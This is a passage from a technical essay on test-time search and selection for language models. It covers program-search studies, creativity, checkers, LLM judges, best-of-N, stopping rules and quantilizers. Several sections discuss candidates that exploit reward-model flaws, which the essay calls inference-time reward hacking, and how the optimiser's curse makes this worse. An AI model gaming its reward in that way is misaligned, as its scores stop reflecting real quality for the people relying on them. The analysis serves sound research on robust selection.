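| TTT-Discover, weight updates | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| TTT-Discover's archive and notes, fixed weights | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

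Building on earlier work doesn't always help. On the minimum overlap problem, independent attempts did better than either method that reused earlier programs without also training the model or keeping notes. They also beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many answers were cut off.

The fixed model with notes had the best score on all three problems. Liu and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and a second search system, and the notes again beat weight updates on every task. With Qwen3-8B, using notes took 83% to 85% less computation than training, even counting the calls to write and read them. Combining training with notes made the results worse on both problems where they tried it.

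This is good evidence that a search can benefit from experience without changing the weights, but it doesn't establish that notes are better than weight updates. The margins are tiny, and Liu and colleagues took the scores for weight updates from the original papers instead of rerunning those methods. The notes also required extra calls to the model beyond the main budget of attempts. The result doesn't settle the dispute about learning linear algebra from a textbook either, because the notes recorded ways to use optimisation techniques that the model very likely knew from training.

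### Training only the planner

Updating a model's weights based on a program's score can also teach the model to avoid a promising plan that failed because of a programming mistake. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, try to avoid this by using two models. A small one reads a summary of the parent program and describes a proposed change in words. A larger, frozen model, GLM-5.2, writes the program. They train only the small model, so it mostly learns which changes are worth proposing.

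They tested the system on four tasks. One was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into as little space as possible. On that task, the system scored 91.89 out of 100 with an eight-billion-parameter planner, compared with 89.40 for the best earlier AI system and 89.10 for the best human solution.

Much of that lead may come from the larger model. When Jiang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to write the programs, the system scored 83.19, compared with 83.72 for training gpt-oss-120b directly. Searching over plans cost about 58% less but didn't find better solutions. But GLM-5.2 scored only 78.36 with OpenEvolve and 83.80 with another frozen-model system, though those runs had different budgets. The best result seems to have needed both a strong model to write the programs and a good search, and the study doesn't show how much of that result came from training the planner.

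### Combining, exploring and transforming

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) explains three kinds of creativity that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, the system of rules that determines what counts as a possible idea in a field. Transformational creativity changes that system so that people can think of things that were inconceivable before, such as non-Euclidean geometry.

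Program searches combine ideas. Liu and colleagues counted programs that kept an idea from their parent and added one from an unrelated branch. On the second inequality, these made up 24.7% of the programs the search chose to build on when it used notes, and 18.6% when it used weight updates. The packing program that Jiang and colleagues' system found combines a layout method similar to the human solution's with simulated annealing, a standard optimisation technique. The organisers of the competition for graphics programs said TTT-Discover's entry used a strategy similar to the best human ones but executed it better.

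*Continually self-improving AI* uses test-time search to explore learning algorithms and argues that AI can try more configurations than researchers could by hand. But trying more settings of a known kind of algorithm doesn't change what kinds of algorithm people can imagine.

Some kinds of combination seem harder for models than others. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) gave 35 models pairs of unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress. The latest version of the study includes GPT-6 Astra. The models had to link the two things through a chain of associations, draw an analogy between them or blend them into something new. A blend requires an abstract idea that fits both. For Adam Smith and bacteria, one model proposed the idea of independent agents whose local signals create order without central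 control, and used it to invent a "market colony" with a division of labour.

Blends scored 10 to 16 percentage points lower than associations and analogies. Schapiro and colleagues call this an abstraction bottleneck, because even the best models struggled to find the shared idea and build a coherent blend on it. But 75 people who did the same tasks also found blending hardest, and scored below nearly every model on each task. The bottleneck may partly reflect how hard it is to find anything in common between two randomly chosen things, and these results don't show that models lack an ability people have.

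The same study also found that about one in five of the concepts models invented shared at least two invented properties with another model's answer to the same question. Such overlap was 2.3 times more likely between two models from the same company than between models from different companies. A search that relies on one model, or on several closely related models, may therefore keep finding the same ideas even when the models are prompted for new ones.

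### Can a search change its own rules?

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that today's agents can combine and explore but not transform. An agent chooses each step by using a model of human writing to predict what is likely to come next. The same model writes any new tools the agent makes for itself, so on their view these tools fill gaps in the existing space without changing it. Agents can extend patterns beyond the examples they have seen, but they can't drop one of the dimensions that define a field or invent a new law to explain the evidence. Franceschelli and Musolesi count a theoretical physics formula that GPT-5.2 derived as an extended pattern, because the model simplified a series of expressions and then guessed the general rule.

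The argument describes a typical single answer better than it describes a search. A model gives unusual ideas a low probability, but usually not zero. A search can keep one unusual result out of thousands and put it in the next prompt, so after many rounds it may reach a program that the model would almost never write in one attempt. To rule out transformation, Franceschelli and Musolesi would have to show that such ideas are too rare to find, or that the search wouldn't select them.

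Recognizing a useful new idea may be harder than generating one. Evolutionary search keeps whatever raises a fixed score, which someone chose under the existing rules. A new geometry might begin as strange definitions that don't improve any known bound, so the search would discard them. A model judging its own ideas could keep such definitions, but it would need to tell the fruitful ones from the useless ones reliably.

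It is easy to instruct a model to change the rules of a particular task. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into search procedures. To combine, the model finds a distant analogy, extracts the mechanism behind it and applies that to the problem. To explore, it changes an existing solution but keeps the rules. To transform, it changes some assumptions about what a solution may look like but keeps the task's essential requirements.

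Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani used GPT-4o to design traffic rules for a one-lane bridge and an electricity tariff, and the transforming procedure had the strongest results on both. On 100 separate tasks, in which a smaller model proposed scientific hypotheses, exploring did best, winning 32.7% of comparisons against 25.5% for the best rival. For the bridge and the tariff, they generated only ten answers per method, which ten PhD students and a language model scored for novelty and usefulness. They also found that the model could propose a meaningful change of rules but fail to carry its consequences into the final answer.

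The experiment shows that the model can, when told to, question an assumption about how a bridge should work. Dropping that assumption is a much smaller change than inventing a new geometry. The model can describe the new traffic rules in familiar words, so the experiment doesn't show that it can form a concept it lacks.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are a better test, because the model can't have learned their solutions in training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that discovery problems by definition require ideas beyond all existing human knowledge. But their formal definition of a discovery only requires a better score than the previous record, and known methods can be enough to achieve that.

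TTT-Discover's record on C₁ seems to be an example of this. The model first tried standard gradient descent methods. It then moved to linear programming, which mathematicians had used on the problem before, and finally learned to focus on the few constraints that were nearly violated. These choices were sensible and nobody suggested them, but they combine and refine existing techniques.

Its minimum overlap solution is more unusual. AlphaEvolve had found a symmetric function with 95 steps, while TTT-Discover found an asymmetric one with 600. The problem never required symmetry, so the search explored a part of the permitted space that earlier solutions hadn't covered, rather than transforming that space. Davide Torlo, a mathematician at Sapienza University of Rome, reviewed the results and found it straightforward to verify that the functions improve the known bounds on both problems. He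 describes finding sharp bounds as challenging, but he doesn't credit the system with a new concept.

Newer systems also attempt problems that require a proof instead of a better number. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős results from September 2026, AI solved 2 of 68 problems within a fixed budget and 5 across all attempts.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. This is far more new mathematics than the program searches have produced. But Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, not whether the proof contains a new and useful idea. Counting manuscripts or solved problems doesn't distinguish a long proof that combines known theorems in a new way from a short one that introduces a definition that changes a field. Mullainathan's view that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May contained small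 new abstractions is more relevant, but it concerns only one result.

Researchers could test for new concepts more directly. In RLAD, one model writes an abstraction for a problem, and the abstraction is scored by how much it raises a solver's success rate on that problem. A researcher could take a new definition from one of the 722 manuscripts, give it to a fresh copy of the model and measure how much it raises the success rate on other hard problems. If the definition helped with many of them, and no equivalent idea appeared in the earlier literature, that would be good evidence that the search had produced a new concept.

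## How should the best candidate be chosen?

A search can produce the right answer and still fail if the system submits a different one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system picks it, if it exists).

More attempts raise the chance that at least one candidate is correct, but they also add wrong candidates that the system might pick instead. For this reason, when Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on MATH, accuracy levelled off near 41% while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, rose to 98%.

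### Exact checks

The safest rule is to return a candidate that passes an exact check, as the card guesser could. An exact check rejects every wrong answer, and few problems have one. Lean comes close for proofs, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass them all and still fail on a case nobody tested.

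Checkers also reject right answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that those used for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers. This does less harm than accepting a wrong answer, which ends the search in failure. If a checker rejects half of all right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the model needs about twice as many attempts but still ends with a right answer.

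*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that repeated attempts look attractive because, in principle, a system can keep generating solutions until one is correct. If the tests are imperfect, though, the system may stop at an incorrect solution that passes.

### A 1% error rate and a rare solution

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model's success probability p is 0.1, a thousand attempts contain about 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones. Nine of the wrong ones pass, so about 92% of the accepted answers are right. If p is 0.001, a thousand attempts contain about one right answer and 999 wrong ones. Ten of the wrong ones pass, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more attempts doesn't change these percentages, because it multiplies the right and wrong answers by the same factor.

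Iyengar gives the general formula. Let τ be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt then passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random candidate from those that pass, then after N attempts

P(success) = (τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The bracket is the chance that at least one candidate passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so success can never exceed τp/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. For the checker in the example, the formula gives these results:

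| Attempts | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Success, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.001 | Success, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 63% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 92% | 9.5% | 6% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 92% | 63% | 9% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% | 9% |

The flawed checker does almost as well as a perfect one when the model makes few attempts. After many attempts, the model has almost certainly found the rare solution, but the system submits a different candidate ten times out of eleven.

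The concepts a model already has therefore affect selection as well as search. If a hint or a learned concept raises p from 0.001 to 0.1, the same checker goes from nearly useless to fairly reliable. At p = 0.001, a checker can accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers if 90% of the answers it accepts are to be right, and each tenfold drop in p makes that requirement ten times as strict. The 40-bit solution in the earlier example would need a checker that accepts only about one in ten trillion wrong answers. This may be one reason why search has produced its clearest discoveries in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or an exact score can reject nearly everything that is wrong.

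### Majority vote

A majority vote needs no checker, but the answers have to be short enough to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, because two correct proofs rarely match word for word.

As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5% of the time, a large vote is almost always right. If it still gives the right answer 30% of the time but gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, with the remaining 30% scattered over many others, a vote of 100 is right about 11% of the time and a vote of 1,000 almost never.

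Voting can score no higher on a benchmark than the share of problems on which the right answer is also the most common one. It is nearly useless when the model finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts, because every wrong answer would have to be even rarer for the right one to win.

### Models as judges

Where no exact check exists, developers often use a language model to judge the candidates, which may be the same model that wrote them. This works best when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with the factors of a 600-digit number. It can't work when the answer is a fact the model has not retained, such as someone's birthday. The bound that Zhao and colleagues proved covers everything the model writes about a question, including its judgments of its own answers.

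Iyengar's measurements suggest that judges often make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. On three sets of programming problems, wrong programs from more capable models also passed the checks more often. Using a different model doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. On MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, so they mostly did poorly on the same problems.

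When judges share mistakes, adding more judgements can make selection worse. Suppose one candidate in ten is right, and a judge approves right answers 90% of the time. A tenth of the wrong answers are persuasive, and the judge approves those 60% of the time and rejects the rest. With one judgement per candidate, 62.5% of the approved answers are right. That share falls to 53% if candidates are approved by a majority of very many judgements, because every persuasive wrong answer is then approved along with every right one.

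Iyengar proves that extra judgements lower the maximum success rate when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Here, the factor is 1.67 for wrong answers and 1.11 for right ones. Real judges met Iyengar's condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

These figures describe language-model judges in general. A model judging its own answers may do worse, because it checks for mistakes with the same weights that produced them. But the classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained suggests that a model can contain information about correctness that its answers don't reveal.

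Outside tools can make a verifier less dependent on its own weights. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong solutions from small language models. It also proves that, in a simple case with two equally likely answers, best-of-N is more accurate when the verifier is better at rejecting the wrong one.

### The highest score

In best-of-N selection, a reward model scores N candidates and the system returns the one with the highest score. Unlike a vote, this can pick an answer that appeared only once. But the score has to distinguish good from bad answers to the same problem, and tests that mix problems make this look easier than it is. Iyengar examined a verifier for software repairs on SWE-bench Verified. A correct candidate outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the comparison mixed candidates from different tasks, but only 75% of the time when both came from the same task. Part of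 the verifier's apparent skill came from giving higher scores on tasks that were easier to solve.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favours candidates whose scores are too high. If a hundred candidates are equally good and their scores contain random errors, the winner is the one with the largest upward error. This is called the optimiser's curse. When quality varies too, the winner is usually better than average but not as good as its score suggests. If quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has a score about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, measured in the spread of quality, but its quality is only 1.8 above. Choosing by true quality would have given a candidate 2.5 above.

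In that example, more candidates still help, but they stop helping if a few bad answers get extremely high scores. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong but always gets the top score because it exploits a flaw in the reward model. The chosen answer is then one of these about 1% of the time with 10 candidates, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. A right answer with p = 0.001 is equally likely to appear among the candidates, so a sample large enough to include one will probably also include a wrong answer that exploits the flaw.

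Accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found this pattern with a three-billion-weight Llama model and a small reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A score that low suggests that the reward model favoured answers that were almost always wrong or unreadable to the grader. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 candidates when the labels contained 25% noise, about the rate at which people disagree when they compare answers.

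### How much a flawed score can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much quality a system loses by trusting a flawed score. They call the loss regret, meaning the difference in true quality between the answers of an ideal policy π* and those that the system returns. Two quantities determine the result. ε² is the average squared error of the score on answers drawn from the model. The other is a coverage coefficient,

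C = E[π*(y) / π(y)],

where π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y and E averages over the ideal policy's answers. A large C means the model rarely gives the best answers. If answers are simply right or wrong, and the ideal policy gives the model's right answers in their usual proportions, then C = 1/p.

With N large enough and R as the highest possible quality, they prove that, up to a constant factor, best-of-N has

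regret ≲ R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The C/N term shrinks as N grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good one. The √(N · ε²) term grows with N. Best-of-N can return any given answer at most N times as often as the model writes it, so the average squared error can be up to N times as large among the returned answers as among all the answers the model writes.

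For example, suppose R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignore the constant and the logarithm. With 100 candidates, each term is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2. With 10,000 candidates, the bound is about 1, so best-of-N might lose everything there was to gain. This is a worst-case bound, but Huang and colleagues prove that the regret does grow this way on some problems. Even with the best choice of N, the regret can be as large as about ε^(2/3).

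Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, returns answer y with a probability close to

π(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ) / β).

Here r̂(y) is the score, λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how cautious the method is. Because an answer's probability can increase only by a limited factor, a rare answer with a mistakenly high score stays fairly rare however many candidates the system draws. With the best β and enough candidates, the bound becomes

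regret ≲ √(C · ε²).

In the example, this is about 0.03, compared with about 0.1 for best-of-N with the best N, again ignoring constants and logarithms. No selection method can improve on this regret guarantee by more than a constant factor.

For right-or-wrong answers, C = 1/p, so the pessimistic bound becomes ε/√p. Best-of-N nearly matches it with a well-chosen N, but both guarantees weaken as solutions get rarer. The 1% checker has an ε² of about 0.01, so at p = 0.001 the bound is above 3. Regret can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the 9% success rate in the table.

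In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a better reward model mattered more than a better selection rule. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, on GSM8K with up to 8,192 candidates per question. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism raised it by 12.4%. Across all tasks, many of the differences between the two rules were not statistically significant, even though the researchers chose the best β for pessimism.

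### The trouble with caution

Yu and colleagues think this form of pessimism is too conservative because it discourages all unusual answers equally, including good ones. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal values on typical answers. A large prediction error means that the answer is unfamiliar to the reward model, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the score. On GSM8K, this raised the best accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy with 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 candidates.

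However, penalizing unfamiliar answers is risky in a search for new ideas, because a correct solution built on a rare concept may be as unfamiliar to the second network as an answer that exploits a flaw. Yu and colleagues tested their method only on benchmarks of known problems, so their results don't show how many unusual but correct solutions it would discard.

Another way to hedge is to choose a candidate at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this rule, called soft best-of-N, and develops a way to set how strongly to favour high scores. The benefits may not carry over to every kind of model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the rule on models that control robots and found only a modest improvement. No single setting was best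 for both safety and task performance under every type of scoring error.

### Scoring each step

Checking each step can make selection more reliable as well as making a search much shorter. In the earlier example of ten steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right, if the 1% checker is applied only to complete solutions, about one in a hundred million of those it accepts is right.

A checker with the same error rates could instead examine each step before the model continues. About 92% of the steps it accepts would be right, so about 42% of the finished solutions would be right throughout, and each would take only about 92 tries. Running the 1% checker on the finished solutions as well would raise the share of right answers to nearly 99%, provided the two checks make different mistakes.

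A verifier that checks each step has to recognise a good step before the solution is complete, as in the four-ideas example. Checking each step also gives the search more chances to pick steps that the verifier overrates, as happened when Snell and colleagues used beam search on easy problems.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) judges partial solutions by sampling completions rather than by scoring them directly. The method completes each partial solution a few times, scores the results and uses the highest scores to predict how good the best of many completions would be. It then spends the rest of the budget on the most promising partial solution. Suppose completions of one partial solution have an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while those of another have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation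 of 0.2. If the scores follow bell curves, the best of 100 completions would score about 0.85 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the method would choose the second despite its lower average.

The prediction depends on the shape of the upper end of the distribution. Li and colleagues scored 5,000 completions each of two partial solutions to a competition problem, and the high scores for both closely followed a bell curve. With the same computation, their method found higher-scoring answers than best-of-N. But they measured success by the reward model's own scores, so some of the gain may come from the optimiser's curse.

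### Training with and without a verifier

A verifier can also help earlier, in training a model to use long answers well. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare two approaches. In verifier-free training, such as distillation, the model imitates an expert's correct solutions. In verifier-based training, such as RLVR, it learns from scores on its own solutions.

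If performance is measured by a reward that stays at zero until the model reaches the right answer and then adds one point for every remaining token, faster solutions earn more. With a budget of H tokens and n training solutions, a model trained by imitation can fall short of the best achievable reward by about H/√n. With a verifier, the shortfall is about H/n. When n grows in proportion to H, the gap between the two methods grows as √H, but it shrinks as a share of the highest possible reward, which grows as H.

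The theorem requires that the base model's solutions to the same problem vary widely in reward, and that a reasonable share of them be better than the model's average. This variety makes imitation harder because the model has to copy many different ways of reaching the answer, while a verifier can pick out the better ones.

In one experiment, simple best-of-N search did better than S1, a model trained by imitation, at a range of token budgets. Setlur and colleagues also found a growing advantage for verifiers when they trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. But the theorem compares training methods, so it is only indirect evidence about how to choose among a fixed model's answers.

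### Quantilizers

Researchers thinking about much more powerful AI systems also worried about maximising a flawed score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The rule starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For a language model, the base distribution could be the answers it normally gives. If q is 1%, the system might draw 10,000 answers and return one of the 100 highest-scoring answers at random.

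The rule limits the expected harm from flaws that the score doesn't detect. Let c(y) be the hidden cost of action y, which is never negative. A quantilizer chooses an action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[c under the base distribution].

Picking from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much hidden harm on average as acting ordinarily, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. The most important result, according to *explained simply quantilizers*, is a proof that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score when we know only the average hidden harm under the base distribution.

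Best-of-N is similar to a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of answers. Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely, so best-of-100 has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer that uses the top 1%. But its choices score slightly lower. On average, the best of 100 candidates is at the 99th percentile of the scores, while a random pick from the top 1% is at the 99.5th. A quantilizer can also draw more candidates without selecting harder on the score. Drawing a million answers and still choosing from the top 1% doesn't raise the limit on hidden harm, whereas best-of-N with a million answers raises it to a million times the ordinary level.

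Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on what can go wrong. *when to use quantilization* argues that quantilizers work best when an action may have unlimited hidden costs but no hidden benefits. If the possible loss is limited, as with a mathematics answer that is at worst wrong, choosing the highest-scoring candidate can be better. If hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

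The guarantee limits rare successes as much as rare disasters. If the model finds the right solution once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% returns it at most 10% of the time, even when it has the highest score. Returning it every time would require a q of 0.1% or less, and the guarantee would then allow a thousand times the ordinary hidden harm. A 40-bit solution would need a q of about one in a trillion, which leaves almost no protection.

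## When should the model stop thinking?

Unlike a selection rule, a stopping rule has to judge whether a candidate is worth its compute before anyone has seen it. Rational metareasoning, a theory that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991, gives a general answer: compute further only while the expected improvement in the final choice is greater than the cost. In the version for language models in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), the value of a computation c is in essence

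VOC(c) = E[value of the best choice after c] − value of the best choice now − cost of c.

If no available computation has a positive value, the model should answer.

More thinking is only valuable if it might change the answer. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, and a right answer is worth $100. Answering now is worth $60 on average. A check that points to the right answer 80% of the time would raise this to $80, so it is worth running if it costs less than $20. But if the model already gives A a 90% chance, the same check is worth nothing. Even if it pointed to B, A would still be more likely, so the model would give the same answer.

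### Pandora's boxes

The economist Martin Weitzman solved one case of this stopping problem in the late 1970s. Several closed boxes each contain a prize of unknown value. You pay a fee for each box you open and may open as many as you like, but you keep only the best prize. For a language model, opening a box means generating a candidate and scoring it.

If the best score so far is z, another candidate with score X improves on it by max(X − z, 0). Weitzman's reservation value is the z at which the expected improvement exactly pays for the cost c:

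c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

When all the boxes are alike, the best policy is to keep sampling until a candidate scores at least z. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each candidate deducts 0.02 from the final result, the equation becomes (1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, so z is 0.8. One candidate in five scores that high, so the search takes five candidates on average and returns an average score of 0.9, or 0.8 after deductions. The best fixed number of candidates is six, which gives only 0.74 after deductions, because it keeps sampling after an early candidate is good and stops too soon when all six are poor.

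When the boxes differ, the rule is to open the one with the highest reservation value first, and to stop when the best prize so far is at least as high as the reservation value of every unopened box. Suppose one plan always scores 0.6, another scores 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0, and trying either subtracts 0.01 from the final score. Their reservation values are 0.59 and 0.9, so the model should try the second plan first. Its average score is only 0.1, but the first plan is still available if it fails.

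Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher knows how the scores are distributed. Under that assumption, a run of bad candidates is bad luck and no reason to stop. In practice, nobody knows the distribution for a new prompt, so a run of bad candidates is evidence that good ones are rare.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) estimates the reservation value, z, during the search. The method fits a curve to the upper half of the scores so far and calculates an optimistic estimate of z. With few samples, the estimate includes a wide margin for error, so the search continues. The margin narrows as more scores come in, and the search stops once the best candidate's score exceeds the estimate.

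Scores from a reward model also mean different things for different prompts. The researchers therefore compare each score v with κ, an estimate of the 99th percentile for that prompt, and convert it to

min(1, 2e^v / (e^v + e^κ)).

A candidate at or above the 99th percentile counts as 1, and one that scores a point below it counts as 0.54.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four models of seven to nine billion weights and two reward models. For the stricter quality targets, it needed 15% to 35% fewer candidates than generating a fixed number per prompt to reach the same average quality. With equal budgets, it found the higher-scoring answer in more than 54% of comparisons at most of the cost settings. Both results use the reward model's scores as the measure of quality, and a search can raise those scores without improving the answers.

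The method is less suited to finding rare solutions. It treats every score above the 99th percentile the same, so it doesn't reward finding an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. The fitted curve also can't predict a jump in quality from an idea that hasn't appeared in any sample yet.

### Giving up after 97 failures

A stopping rule can allow for the possibility that the model lacks the concept it needs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that each attempt's success probability p is zero and a 70% chance that it is 0.02. A solution adds 100 to the payoff, each attempt subtracts 0.5, and an exact checker identifies a right answer.

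If p is 0.02, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.98^n. If p is zero, they always fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is solvable after n failures is

0.7 × 0.98^n / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.98^n).

If p is the chance that the problem is solvable, the expected gain from another attempt is 100 × 0.02 × p = 2p. The model should continue while this gain is above 0.5, which is when p is above 25%.

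| Failures so far | Chance that p is 0.02 | Expected gain from the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1.40 |
| 25 | 58% | 1.17 |
| 50 | 46% | 0.92 |
| 75 | 34% | 0.68 |
| 96 | 25.1% | 0.502 |
| 97 | 24.7% | 0.495 |

Another attempt is still barely worth making after 96 failures, but not after 97. A solver that treated p as fixed at 0.02 would calculate an expected gain of 2 from every attempt and never stop, so it would use unlimited compute on three problems in ten.

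With this rule, the model solves 60% of such problems and makes 59 attempts on average. The average profit per problem is 30.6, compared with 25.9 if it gives up after 50 failures and 21.6 if it gives up after 200. About a quarter of the problems it abandons are solvable. By the 3/n bound, 97 failures only put p below about 0.03, so p could still be 0.02. The model gives up because another attempt would lower the expected profit, even though the problem may be solvable.

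The stopping point is not very sensitive to the starting assumptions. The model should stop after 164 failures if there is a 10% chance that the concept is missing, and after 55 if there is a 50% chance. If a solution is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the model should stop after 224 failures.

Real problems have different values of p. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same Bayesian update to a whole benchmark. When the failure rate follows a power law with exponent b, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is roughly b/n for large n. They measured an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval. With the values in the example, that model should give up on a problem after about 68 failures.

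### When one step ahead is far enough

The calculation covers only the next attempt, but it gives the same answer as planning the whole search because each failure makes the next success less likely. Once an attempt would lose money on average, so would every later attempt, and so would any series of them. Before that point, making one more attempt and then stopping is better than stopping now. This holds for any mixture of values of p, as long as p stays fixed for each problem and the attempts are independent.

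A stopping rule that looks only one step ahead fails when unsuccessful tries bring a solution closer. Suppose a combination lock has 1,000 settings, each try costs $0.15 and opening the lock is worth $100. The first try has an expected return of $0.10, which is less than it costs, so someone following the rule would walk away. But trying the settings in order takes about 500 tries on average and costs $75, which leaves a profit of $25. Each unsuccessful try rules out a setting, so the next is more likely to succeed.

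A step in a long chain of thought can depend on later steps for its value, as the first half of a proof may be worthless without the second. To account for this, *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the improvement it brings if the solver continues in the best possible way, minus a penalty for the computation used in the whole sequence. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes work on human planning that also includes the later thoughts a computation makes possible when calculating its value.

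### What to try instead

The model should interrupt its attempts much earlier when it has a good alternative. Suppose it can also consult a reference library, which costs 5 and has a 10% chance of leading to the solution, whatever caused the earlier failures. That is a 2% chance of success per unit of cost. At first, another attempt is better value, because it costs 0.5 and has a 1.4% chance of success, or 2.8% per unit. After 42 failures, the chance that another attempt will succeed falls below 1%, and the library becomes the better choice. If the library doesn't help, the model can return to sampling until it reaches 97 failures.

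The best alternative to more thinking depends on why the model is failing. If the answer is an arbitrary fact outside the weights, the model needs retrieval, and even ten attempts beforehand are of little use. If all the attempts followed the same plan, their failures are mainly evidence against that plan, and p may be much higher with a different one. If the model still fails when given a hint and an explanation of the concept, it may need further training, which is usually worthwhile only if many problems need the same concept.

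If none of these is worthwhile, the model should decline to answer. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers to SimpleQA questions when it reasoned for longer. In 93% of the cases where longer reasoning removed a false answer, the model declined to answer rather than giving the correct one.

A question may also have no answer because it is ambiguous or badly posed. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a rule that aims to stop reasoning on as many of these questions as possible while limiting how often it stops on answerable ones. With a 5% limit, the rule should wrongly stop at most about 50 of 1,000 answerable questions. This guarantee lets developers decide in advance how many good solutions they are willing to lose.

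### Forecasts inside a chain of thought

Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, apply Weitzman's idea to a chain of thought in progress. They attach a small network to a frozen reasoning model and train it to forecast the chance of a right answer after t more tokens. If ψ(t) is this forecast, R is the value of the best answer so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the cost per token, the model continues if

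ψ(t) · (1 − R) > λt

for some t. This is the same test as in the 97-failures example, except that the forecast comes from the text the model has written and the test looks at many possible lengths.

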